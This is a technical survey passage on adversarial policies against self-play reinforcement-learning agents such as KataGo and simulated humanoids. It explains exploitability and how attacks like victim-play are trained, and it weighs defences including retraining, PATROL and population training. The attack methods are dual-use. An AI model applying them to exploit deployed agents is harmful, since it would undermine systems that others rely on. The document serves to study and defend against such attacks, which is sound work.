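# Defending self-play reinforcement learning agents against adversarial policies

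## Self-play, exploitability and adversarial policies

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against current or past copies of itself. The program needs no human teacher, and its opponent improves as fast as it does. Programs trained this way have beaten world champions at Go and the video game Dota 2. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, also learned by self-play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reported an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to outplay any human. This opponent is weak enough at Go that amateurs beat it. It wins by steering KataGo into positions where KataGo blunders.

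Researchers call such an opponent an adversary, the program it attacks the victim, and the strategy it learns an adversarial policy. Gleave and colleagues described the first adversarial policies in 2020, in contests between simulated humanoids. Since then, several groups have tried to train agents that no such adversary can beat. Judging their results requires a few ideas from game theory.

### Best responses and exploitability

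In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Its strategy, or policy, assigns a probability to each action given what the agent has observed. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network. In a two-player zero-sum game, such as Go, chess or two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss.

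A best response is a strategy with the highest average score against a fixed opponent. Two players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give the same average score, called the value of the game. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy averages at least that value against any opponent.

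Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, write $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for the first player's average score and define

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi)=\frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1,\pi_2')}{2}.$$

The first term is the payoff of a best response to the second player's strategy, which equals the value of the game plus the best responder's gain. The second term is the first player's payoff against a best response, which equals the value minus that best responder's gain. The value cancels in the subtraction, so the formula gives the average of the two gains, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

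Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2, and that a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so they average 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per game. Always playing rock averages 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and always playing scissors averages 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. No mixture of the three moves can do better than the best of them, so always playing paper is the best response. Because the value of the game is zero, the player's exploitability is 0.3. A player who chooses each move with probability 1/3 has an exploitability of zero.

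Suppose an attacker tests the same player with scissors and with rock but never tries paper. Both attacks lose on average, so the attacker wrongly concludes that the player has no weakness. The same error is possible in any game. Exploitability is a maximum over all possible opponents, so a search through only some of them can underestimate it but not overestimate it. As Wang and colleagues note, an adversarial policy therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability. If the players alternate colours and a win scores 1 and a loss −1, a 97% win rate against KataGo is an average score of 0.94 out of a possible 1, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.94.

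Exact exploitability figures exist only for games of modest size. Rudolph and colleagues wrote code that computes exploitability in under two minutes for five games, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The largest of the five has about 27 million information states (situations that a player can tell apart). Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible states, so nobody can compute a best response to a Go program.

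### Where self-play converges and where it cycles

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) describe naive self-play as a loop that trains an agent until it beats its current version, then replaces that version with the newly trained one. The loop makes steady progress if the game is transitive, which they define as every agent having a rating and the outcome between two agents depending only on the difference between their ratings. In such a game, an agent that beats the latest version also beats all earlier ones.

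Rock-paper-scissors has no such ratings. If the self-play loop starts with an agent that always plays rock, its successor plays paper, the next plays scissors, and the one after that plays rock again. Each agent beats the one before it, yet every agent has an exploitability of 1, the maximum in this game. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between such agents splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and remark that few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic.

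Wang and colleagues report that their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. This result goes against the expectation that the cyclic part would fade among strong players, at least for opponents trained to find an exception. They cite 2020 work by Czarnecki and others that supported this expectation by arguing that real games such as Go become more transitive as skill rises.

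In fictitious play, an older procedure that George Brown proposed in 1951, each player repeatedly computes a best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. If both players start again from rock and break ties in favour of the move not just played, each plays rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock, paper. After these ten rounds the average strategy is rock 0.4, paper 0.3 and scissors 0.3, and its exploitability has dropped from 1 to 0.1. The individual moves still cycle and only their average approaches the equilibrium, so a program has to store or learn the average and play that.

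Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, carried this idea over to machine learning. Their agents learn an approximate best response by reinforcement learning from recorded games, and separately learn to imitate their own average behaviour. The guarantee behind the method comes from a general form of fictitious play in which, at round $t$, the average strategy moves a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the way towards a response that falls short of the best one by at most $\epsilon_t$. The average converges to a Nash equilibrium under these conditions:

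- The game belongs to a suitable class, which includes two-player zero-sum games.
- The shortfall $\epsilon_t$ tends to zero, so that the responses become exact in the limit.
- The step $\alpha_t$ tends to zero while the sum of all steps is infinite. The average then settles down, but never so early that a bad start remains in it for good.
- Any random disturbance in the updates averages out over time.

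Brown's original procedure satisfies them with $\alpha_t = 1/t$ and no shortfall at all.

Large self-play systems do not meet these conditions. Many train against the current network and keep no average over their history. The requirement on $\epsilon_t$ is harder to satisfy. Czempin and Gleave (2022) point out in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that deep reinforcement learning may never reach a best response, because training can stall in a local minimum or the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy. Even when each response is good, computing it requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, and fictitious play may need very many responses.

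Researchers still dispute how badly naive self-play fails in practice. Rudolph and colleagues agree that policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly towards actions with higher reward, generally cycle or diverge in self-play. But they suspected that earlier comparisons had tuned these methods poorly. Across 7,000 training runs on five games, ordinary policy-gradient methods with a strong bonus for random play reached exploitability as low as or lower than that of deep-learning versions of fictitious play and its relatives. They warn that four of the five games resemble one another and that every run stopped at 10 million steps. A method that ranks better can also still be exploitable, and nobody can check how exploitable it is in a game the size of Go.

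### What the attacker may do

Most research on adversarial policies uses the same threat model, or set of assumptions about what the attacker can and cannot do. The attacker controls one of the two players in an ordinary game and makes only legal moves, which against KataGo means placing stones or passing. It cannot otherwise alter the board or the victim's inputs. Most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning instead added small disturbances to what the victim observed.

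The victim is frozen, so its weights stay fixed while the adversary trains, as they do when a company releases a finished model. The attacker has gray-box access, meaning it can run the victim's network on any input but cannot read the weights or compute gradients through them. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least this access. Czempin and Gleave assume somewhat less access, where the attacker can train against the fixed victim but cannot inspect its weights.

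Wang and colleagues use this access in a procedure called victim-play. The adversary starts as a random network and plays against the frozen victim, and only the adversary's own moves are recorded as training data. Like KataGo, the adversary chooses moves by tree search, which explores possible continuations and evaluates them with a neural network. Wherever the victim is to move in this search, the adversary queries the victim's network to find the replies it is likely to give, whereas an ordinary self-play program models its opponent as a copy of itself. An untrained adversary would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little, so training begins with early versions of the victim and moves on to later versions and deeper search.

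A high win rate alone would not prove an exploit, because an attacker could also win by training a better Go program for longer or by searching more deeply than the victim does. Wang and colleagues therefore also track how much compute the adversary uses in training and play, and they look for non-transitivity, where a baseline player loses to the victim but beats the adversary.

Training an opponent against a frozen agent can also measure how exploitable the agent is. Poker researchers could not compute the best response to a strategy in full-scale no-limit hold'em, so they used local best response, which combined a shallow search with poker-specific rules to give a lower bound on exploitability. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues generalised this method by replacing the poker rules with deep reinforcement learning and search. The trained opponent's average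 score estimates a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. Wang and colleagues report that this method won 90% of games against a replica of DeepMind's AlphaZero playing Go without search, and 65% when the replica examined 800 positions per move. They judge the replica at that setting to be at least as strong as a top-200 professional.

Versions of the test that omit the search take less compute. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one in which a standard policy-gradient learner trains to convergence against each frozen policy. The learner ended with a win rate above one half against every method in the comparison, including two that train against pools of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* concludes that none of the methods came close to equilibrium, but the threshold doesn't support this, since a win rate slightly above one half would be compatible with a small exploitability.

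### Three definitions of robustness

Exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Any practical Go program is exploitable to some degree because perfect play is computationally infeasible, but a flaw that would take centuries of computing to find matters less than one that can be found in a week. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes three more practical standards.

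The first is human robustness. It is defined using an all-knowing observer who watches the program play and can hand its decisions to a person of ordinary skill at any moment. The program is human-robust against a given set of opponents if there is no moment at which that person would consistently and intentionally achieve a substantially better result. The observer picks the moment because the person could not be expected to foresee where a superhuman program will fail. The person gets no hindsight, and requiring consistency excludes lucky guesses. In Go, a substantially better result means turning a loss into a win. One reliable attack that an amateur could parry is enough to show that a program is not human-robust.

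Training-compute robustness puts a price on the attack. For a victim $\pi$ and a tolerated failure level $p$, it is

$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}}\{\,C(\tau) : \pi_\tau \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a fraction } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\},$$

where $\tau$ is a way of training an adversary, $C(\tau)$ its computing cost and $\pi_\tau$ the adversary it produces. The adversary may not use more computation per move than the victim. Nobody can try every training method in $\mathcal{T}$, so each successful attack yields only an upper bound. One bound comes free: repeating the victim's own training produces an equal player, which wins half the time, so $R_{0.5}$ cannot exceed what the victim cost to train. Tseng and colleagues often state the measure as a share of that cost. Wang and colleagues trained their 97% adversary with less than 14% of KataGo's computation (about 10% on the later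 estimate of Tseng and colleagues), which puts KataGo's relative robustness at $p = 0.03$ below 0.14.

Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which the victim's win rate against an adversary rises as the victim computes more per move. Tseng and colleagues compare it with the rate at which a program improves against a copy of itself held to a fixed amount of compute. KataGo also did badly on this measure. Go researchers count search in visits, the number of positions examined per move. When KataGo's search increased roughly 2,400-fold, from 4,096 visits to 10 million, the adversary's win rate fell only from 97% to 72%.

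A program can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Some of the defended Go programs that Tseng and colleagues tested beat particular adversaries when they searched more deeply, but those adversaries had taken little compute to train and used tricks that would not have fooled an amateur.

### Why the test needs a fresh adversary

The obvious way to defend an agent is to train it on games against the adversary that beat it, but this can leave the agent just as exploitable. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors player from earlier, having lost to paper, changes its mixture to rock 0.3, paper 0.2 and scissors 0.5. The old adversary, still playing paper, now loses 0.2 a game, so the defence looks successful if the player is tested only against that adversary. But an opponent who switches to rock wins 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 a game, the same as paper won before, so the player's exploitability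 has not changed.

Czempin and Gleave describe the corresponding risk for neural networks, which is that training against one adversary may only move the victim to a new local equilibrium where it withstands the opponents it trained against but remains vulnerable to others. The way to test for this is to freeze the defended agent and train a new adversary against it.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 20.4 days on a single V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. The patched program was about as strong as the original and was no longer vulnerable to this attack. But a new adversary trained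 against it learned to capture large rings of KataGo's stones, and won all 1,048 test games against the patched program playing without search.

A new adversary that fails is weaker evidence than one that succeeds. Estimates of exploitability err on the low side and estimates of training-compute robustness err on the high side, so a weak attack makes the defence look better on both measures. Fine-tuning an old adversary is often quicker than training from scratch, but it may lead back to a variant of the old strategy, so Tseng and colleagues started some of their attacks from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned to capture rings. They also include the full training compute of the starting network in every adversary's total, so that an attack built on an earlier one does not appear to have used less compute than it did.

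## Simulated humanoids retrained against a known adversary

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the adversarial policy attack and reported the earliest attempt to defend an agent against it. The experiments used simulated robots that compete in pairs, which Bansal and others had trained by self-play and released in 2018. These robots were among the strongest agents available for such games.

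### The games and the attack

The contests run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each agent senses the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues used four games:

- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it.
- Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between a kicker and a goalkeeper.
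- In Sumo Humans, two humanoids meet in a round arena and the one still standing after the other falls is the winner.
- Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

Bansal's agents had trained against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps (moments at which the agents act). The adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, 1.5% to 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method. It received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries per victim from different random starts and kept the best.

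In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary beat the runner in 86% of games, whereas the normal blocker won 47%. The adversary never stood up but collapsed into a contorted heap, and the runner fell over without being touched. In Sumo Humans, the adversary couldn't do this because it would lose as soon as it fell, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the arena. One victim fell while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against two other victims, it won 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did.

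The results in the other two games were less striking. In Kick and Defend, the adversary did better against the typical kicker than any of the pretrained goalkeepers did, but goalkeepers that moved at random or not at all also won 30% to 50% of games. In Sumo Ants, the adversary seldom won. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary with fewer joints has fewer ways to influence what the victim observes. An ant's joint positions take 15 numbers to describe, and a humanoid's take 24. However, ants and humanoids also move and balance differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of joints.

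### What the victim saw

To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from it, substituting a fixed value typical of the start of a game. The runner's losses against the normal blocker rose from 47% to 78%, but it won 99% of games against the adversary.

The adversary was winning through what the runner observed. It used the same policy against both runners, so if it had been winning by getting in the way, it should have beaten the blinded runner too. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so the runner could cope with unfamiliar opponents unless they had been trained to beat it.

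This explanation fits some of the games better than others. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) reran the attack and the blinding test in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*. Blinding the victim to the adversary raised the share of games that the victim won or drew from 48% to 97% in You Shall Not Pass and from 45% to 97% in Kick and Defend. In Sumo Humans, that share rose only from 65% to 68%, and the victim's outright wins fell from 34% to 12%. Hiding the adversary is therefore not a general defence, and even where it works, the agent plays worse against normal opponents.

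### Retraining and the second attack

Gleave and colleagues then tried to repair the runner in You Shall Not Pass. They froze the adversary and kept training the runner against it, with the same learning procedure they had used for the attack. One copy of the runner trained against only the adversary, and another trained against either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random before each game.

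Both retrained copies of the runner learned to beat the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. The copy trained only against the adversary lost its skill against the normal blocker. The copy trained against both opponents kept more of this skill, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, up from 48% against the original runner.

The researchers then froze each retrained runner and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the old one had before the defence. They used a different tactic, lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner.

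The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so its weakness to tripping predated the retraining. The first attack had used an easier way to win. Retraining removed the weakness behind that attack and left the undiscovered one in place, whereas in the rock-paper-scissors example it created a new weakness.

Gleave and colleagues saw some promise in the defence because it had forced the adversary to win by physical contact instead of by confusing the runner. They proposed training against a growing population of adversaries, which Czempin and Gleave later tested. But their evidence came from one game with one pretrained runner, and the second adversary's win rate does not indicate that the runner had become harder to beat.

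### Stronger attacks on the same games

Later researchers improved the attack before the defence. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 method by Xian Wu and others that adds a second goal to the adversary's training. Besides winning, the adversary tries to make the victim's actions differ as much as possible from what they would be without its influence. This method won more often than the original attack in You Shall Not Pass and in a simulated game of Pong. Wu's group also retrained victims against the adversaries that had beaten them, and, as usual, the victims learned to beat those particular adversaries.

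The 2021 attack by Guo and colleagues starts from the observation that many competitive games are not exactly zero-sum. Designers often give both players the same reward for a draw, or add small rewards along the way for good behaviour. An adversary that maximises its own reward may then do little to reduce the victim's. Their adversary instead maximises the difference

$$V^{\alpha}-V^{\nu},$$

where $V^{\alpha}$ is the adversary's expected total reward and $V^{\nu}$ is the victim's. The attacker must be able to see the victim's rewards as well as play against it, and training takes about 1.4 times as long. In a strictly zero-sum game the new goal is equivalent to the old one.

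The gain was largest in the strategy video game StarCraft II, which Guo and colleagues ran on a small map. Their adversary won 98% of games, and the older attack won 31%. The average improvement was 24 percentage points in You Shall Not Pass and 8 in Kick and Defend.

In Sumo Ants, the game is a draw if an ant leaves the arena without having touched its opponent, and only the new adversary learned to exploit this by jumping out. A win scores 1,000 points, and a loss or a draw scores −1,000, so an adversary rewarded only for its own points gains nothing by drawing instead of losing. The new adversary is rewarded for the difference between its points and the victim's, which is −2,000 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It avoided defeat in about 88% of games, and blinding the victim made no difference.

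Guo and colleagues then retrained the victims on an equal mix of normal games and games against the adversary. The table gives the percentage of games that each victim won or drew. "Old" is the adversary from Gleave and colleagues' attack, and "new" is the one from Guo and colleagues' attack.

| Game | Not retrained, faces new | Retrained on old, faces old | Retrained on old, faces new | Retrained on new, faces new |
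|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 26 | 73 | 35 | 68 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 30 | 91 | 86 | 93 |
| Sumo Humans | 63 | 80 | 71 | 90 |
| Sumo Ants | 97 | 93 | 91 | 98 |
| StarCraft II | 2 | 87 | 4 | 89 |

Retraining always worked against the adversary used for it, but whether the protection carried over to a new adversary depended on the game. Most of it did in You Shall Not Pass, but the StarCraft II agent retrained against the old adversary avoided defeat in only 4% of games against the new one. Victims retrained against the new adversary did well against both, so Guo and colleagues recommended retraining against the strongest attack available.

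Their victims also kept their skill against normal opponents better than Gleave and colleagues' runner had. In StarCraft II, the retrained agent's win rate against another ordinary agent rose from 46% to 83%. Training on a higher proportion of matches against the adversary generally made the victim more robust to it but weaker against normal play, and no single proportion was best in every game.

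These results do not show that the retrained victims were hard to exploit, because both adversaries in the table had trained against the original victims. Guo and colleagues did not train a new adversary against any retrained victim. Gleave's runner would also have looked well defended under this test. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2023) later reported in *Imitating Opponent to Win* that an adversary that also learns to imitate its victim outperforms earlier attacks in four MuJoCo games.

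### PATROL and its proof

Retraining responds to the most recent attack. The defence in *PATROL* instead trains the agent towards a Nash equilibrium from the start. Guo and colleagues considered alternating between retraining the victim and the adversary, but found that the strategies cycled without converging, even in matching pennies.

PATROL keeps a pool of $K$ pairs of policies, with one policy in each pair for each side of the game. In every round, each policy plays the opposing policies in the pool, then trains with PPO against the one that beats it most thoroughly. Ordinary self-play does not select opponents for the weaknesses they expose. At the end, all the policies play one another, and the strongest on each side becomes the finished agent.

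The accompanying theorem states that the resulting pair $(\pi^1_*,\pi^2_*)$ satisfies

$$V(\pi^1,\pi^2_*)-\epsilon\;\le\;V(\pi^1_*,\pi^2_*)\;\le\;V(\pi^1_*,\pi^2)+\epsilon$$

for every alternative $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$, where $V$ is the first player's expected reward. In words, the pair is a Nash equilibrium to within $\epsilon$. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The game is two-player and zero-sum, and both players act at the same time. The guarantee does not extend to games with alternating turns, such as Go and poker.
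- Expected reward changes smoothly as the policies change.
- The program plays enough games to estimate expected rewards to within $\epsilon$, and its neural network fits those estimates closely. A theorem ensures that some network can do so, but not that training will find it.
- The learning rate stays within limits that depend on the current gradients and on how far the pair still is from equilibrium.
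- $K$ is large enough that, once training settles, the pool contains a best response to each finished policy.

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. If a pool reliably contained the best response to every agent, nobody would need to search for adversaries. Guo and colleagues used $K=2$ in their experiments.

The proof also has a gap. To show that each update brings the policy closer to equilibrium, it uses the inequality

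$$\langle g,\;\pi_i-\pi_*\rangle\;\le\;V(\pi_i)-V(\pi_*),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the first player's current policy, $\pi_*$ its equilibrium policy, $g$ the gradient at $\pi_i$, and the opponent is the same throughout. This holds if $V$ is concave in the policy, meaning that its graph curves downwards like a dome. The earlier step from which Guo and colleagues derive it compares only one policy with the next, which is not enough. Without concavity the inequality can fail. Where the gradient is zero, it implies that the equilibrium policy scores no better than the current one, but a function with several peaks can be flat at the top of a low one. The theorem is supposed to cover exactly such functions.

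In one of the test games in *PATROL*, one player picks $x$ to minimise $f(x,y)=x^3-9x^2-2x^3y^2$ and the other picks $y$ to maximise it, both between −50 and 50. Guo and colleagues give the equilibrium as $(6,0)$, where $f=-108$, and report that PATROL finds it. But if $y$ stays at 0, the first player can move to $x=-50$ and bring $f$ down to −147,500. So $(6,0)$ is only a local equilibrium, where small changes don't help but a large one does, and an adversarial policy is a large change of this kind.

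Even a corrected proof would not cover the agents that Guo and colleagues trained. The proof assumes that each policy is updated directly along its exact gradient, whereas PPO adjusts the weights of a neural network using a sample of games. The theorem also doesn't guarantee any particular win rate, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, because the guaranteed score depends on the value of the game, which is unknown for the robot games.

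The experiments support PATROL better than the theorem does, because Guo and colleagues trained fresh adversaries against the finished agents. They used both the original attack and Wu's in the four robot games, in Pong and in StarCraft II. In the robot games, the adversaries trained for up to 30 million timesteps and won less often against PATROL's agents than against self-play agents, though only slightly less often in Sumo Ants. PATROL took 41.5 hours to train in You Shall Not Pass, compared with 24 for self-play.

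On average, no attack beat a PATROL agent more often than the agent's own training partner did. Guo and colleagues read this as confirmation of the guarantee, but it also shows that the attacks were weak. The training partner is itself a possible opponent, so an adversary that does worse than the partner has not found a best response. Stronger attacks narrowed PATROL's advantage over self-play. When Guo and colleagues applied their own 2021 attack to a version of You Shall Not Pass with added rewards, the newly trained adversary won about 71% of games against PATROL's agent on one side and 77% against the self-play agent.

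### A guarantee against partial control

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, prove a different guarantee. They consider an attacker who has only partly taken over the other agent, as in a hijacking that meets resistance. At each step the agent follows the attacker's policy $\tilde\pi$ with probability $\epsilon$ and its original policy $\hat\pi$ otherwise:

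$$\pi_\alpha=(1-\epsilon)\,\hat\pi+\epsilon\,\tilde\pi.$$

Setting $\epsilon=1$ gives the attacker the full control that Gleave and colleagues assumed. For smaller values, Liu and colleagues prove that the attack can change the victim's expected reward by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The bound is loose for long games. With $\gamma=0.99$, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.005.

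Liu and colleagues' defence trains the victim and the attacker together but at different speeds. If the attacker adapts much faster, it can approach its best response before the victim has changed much, so the victim learns to improve its worst-case result instead of its result against one particular attack. They prove that the procedure converges to the most robust victim policy in a polynomial number of steps. The result is specific to the chosen $\epsilon$ and the original policy $\hat\pi$, and the most robust policy may still lose often if the game favours the attacker.

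A convergence theorem applies to a trained network only if the training run meets the theorem's conditions. If the attacker stops improving before it reaches a best response, the victim learns to defend against an attack that is not the worst it could face. The evidence that the method works for neural networks is therefore experimental. In Robosumo, another simulated wrestling game, Liu and colleagues found that their victims were less exploitable than those trained by self-play or by adversarial training in which attacker and victim learn at the same speed.

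### When the adversary harms itself

Gleave and colleagues restricted their attack to zero-sum games because even the best policy may be exploitable in a cooperative activity such as driving, where a driver who doesn't mind crashing can disrupt anyone's journey. *PATROL* also assumes opposed interests. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies attacks in settings with more than two parties, notes this limitation.

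The ant that jumps out of the arena is a mild case of this problem, since it accepts a penalty to deny its opponent a win. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) calls such behaviour self-sabotage, meaning that an agent acts against its own incentive in the underlying game because the training objective rewards doing so. In the paper's example, two players share the same payoff. The victim chooses between A and B, but one of the adversary's actions, E, gives both players −1 whatever the victim does. An adversary trained to minimise the victim's reward always plays E, and the victim learns nothing because neither of its actions helps.

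Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be rational in a weak sense: its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that its partner could follow. Formally, the adversary chooses $\pi_i$ to maximise its adversarial objective subject to

$$\exists\,\pi'_{-i}\ \text{ such that }\ \pi_i\in \mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-i}),$$

where $\mathrm{BR}$ is the set of best responses. This excludes E. If the victim plays A, the adversary can still play D, which suits a partner who plays B, and the victim can now improve by playing B more often. Training settles when the victim plays A and B half the time each, which gives it an expected payoff of at least 0.5 against any rational partner. In a zero-sum game the constraint changes nothing, because hurting the victim as much as possible is already a best response to it.

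A learning program can't check this condition directly, so the method, rational policy gradient, adds a helper called a manipulator. The adversary trains only to maximise its own reward while playing with the manipulator. The manipulator computes how changes in its own play would alter the adversary's next learning steps, then adjusts its play so that what the adversary learns will hurt the real victim. The adversary also plays a small share of its training games with the real victim, since otherwise it might play badly only because the victim was unfamiliar. Lauffer and colleagues discard the manipulators after training.

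The paper reports that, in several cooperative and mixed-interest games, the method avoided self-sabotage, found flaws in already trained agents and produced agents that were more robust to unfamiliar partners than those trained with existing methods. The protection is narrower than the kind sought in zero-sum games. Training prepares the victim for partners whose behaviour would make sense with at least one possible partner, but it still loses a point whenever its partner plays E.

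## Laser Tag and Simple Push agents trained against a population

In You Shall Not Pass, retraining taught the simulated runner to beat one adversary, but a new adversary then beat it with a different tactic. Czempin and Gleave conjectured that such defences fail because the victim meets too few kinds of adversary. They trained agents from the start against a population of separately trained opponents, then attacked the resulting agents with new adversaries. Tseng and colleagues later similarly suspected that a Go program may explore too little when its only opponent matches it in strength and reasoning.

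### From tuning settings to supplying opponents

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "population-based training" for a method of tuning hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that engineers usually fix before training begins. Many copies of a network train in parallel with different settings. From time to time, the method replaces the weights and settings of a poorly performing copy with those of a better one, changes the settings slightly and continues training. The copies do not need to play each other, and the researchers also used the method to tune a machine translation system.

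Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained a population of 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. They drew each agent's team-mates and opponents from this population, favouring players of similar skill. They still used the population to tune the hyperparameters, along with the rewards that each agent assigned to events such as capturing a flag.

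To test how exploitable the agents were, two professional games testers played against a fixed pair of them for twelve hours. Even after that practice, the testers won only 25% of games. But this was a very small search for weaknesses. A game lasts five minutes, so the testers could play at most 144 games, whereas a trained adversary learns from millions of moves.

Czempin and Gleave use the population only as a source of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* also uses the term this way, for training against a population of different policies.

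### The training procedure

The goal of the defence is a minimax strategy, which leaves the strongest possible adversary with as little reward as possible:

$$\min_{\pi_\nu}\,\max_{\pi_\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_\alpha\big(S^{(t)},A_\alpha^{(t)},A_\nu^{(t)},S^{(t+1)}\big)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\nu$ is the victim's policy, $\pi_\alpha$ is the adversary's policy, and $R_\alpha$ is the adversary's reward at each step, which depends on the current state, both players' actions and the next state. As before, $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In a two-player zero-sum game, the solution is a Nash equilibrium.

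Nobody can search over every possible adversary, so Czempin and Gleave substitute $n$ trained opponents. They call the agent they want to defend the protagonist, and alternate between two steps:

1. Freeze the protagonist and train all $n$ opponents against it.
2. Freeze the opponents and train the protagonist against all of them.

The protagonist and each opponent train for the same total number of timesteps. All learn by PPO, the policy-gradient method that Gleave and colleagues used for their attack. The opponents have the same network architecture and objective, and differ only in the random seed that sets their initial weights.

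Czempin and Gleave give two reasons to expect training against a population to work. A new adversary learns in much the same way as the opponents did, so it will probably resemble one of them. And if the opponents are varied enough, the protagonist may find it easier to learn one generally sound strategy than a separate counter-strategy for each. The resemblance is likely only if the attacker uses a similar learning method. Czempin and Gleave tested the defence against the original PPO attack, which is a favourable case for it, and they acknowledge that a different attack might succeed.

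The procedure does not force the opponents to differ. If there were a single best response to the frozen protagonist and every opponent found it, training the protagonist against 80 opponents would be no more useful than training it against one. The method therefore relies on imperfect training to leave the opponents with different strategies.

The closest earlier defence came from autonomous driving. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) found that adversarial vehicles could cause cars trained by imitation learning to crash, even when the adversaries were limited to causing preventable collisions. They then trained the cars against an ensemble of adversaries. A car that treats every other vehicle as an attacker may drive badly in normal traffic, so they added a penalty for departing from the original driving style. Czempin and Gleave instead studied zero-sum games, the setting for which self-play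 was designed.

### Two small games

In Laser Tag, two agents move around a grid and score points by tagging each other with a beam of light. Obstacles block both movement and beams. Each agent sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to the sides and 2 behind, so its opponent is often out of view. Czempin and Gleave made the game zero-sum by also taking a point from the tagged agent. The game is symmetric, so an adversary with an average score above zero is beating its victim.

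In Simple Push, an aggressor and a defender move around a space containing two landmarks. One landmark is the target, but only the defender knows which. The aggressor's reward increases with the defender's distance from the target and decreases with its own. The defender receives the negative of this reward. To find the target, the aggressor has to watch where the defender goes.

The attack failed in the ordinary version of Simple Push. Gleave and colleagues had suggested that adversaries do better when they can influence more of what the victim observes, so Czempin and Gleave added a message channel. Each agent can send one of 50 tokens, which the other agent sees. The tokens don't affect movement or reward, and neither agent has any reason to send the other useful information, so an optimal agent would ignore them, but they may confuse a suboptimal one.

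Czempin and Gleave tried channels of 10, 25, 50, 100 and 1,000 tokens. Attacks succeeded with 50 or more and failed with fewer than 25. Larger channels made training slower and less stable, so they used 50 in the main experiments.

The weakness in Simple Push was therefore partly artificial. A designer could remove it by hiding the tokens from the victim, which would restore the version of the game where the attack failed. Simple Push mainly tests whether a population can teach an agent to ignore a useless input, which is easier than preparing for an unknown strategy.

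### Attacks on the self-play agents

Czempin and Gleave trained each victim for 25 million timesteps. Earlier researchers had used 3 million for self-play in Laser Tag and 625,000 in Simple Push, so the victims had ample training. For each setting, Czempin and Gleave trained five victims from different random seeds and attacked each with three adversaries, for a total of 15 attacks. The adversaries trained for up to 50 million timesteps, twice as long as the victims.

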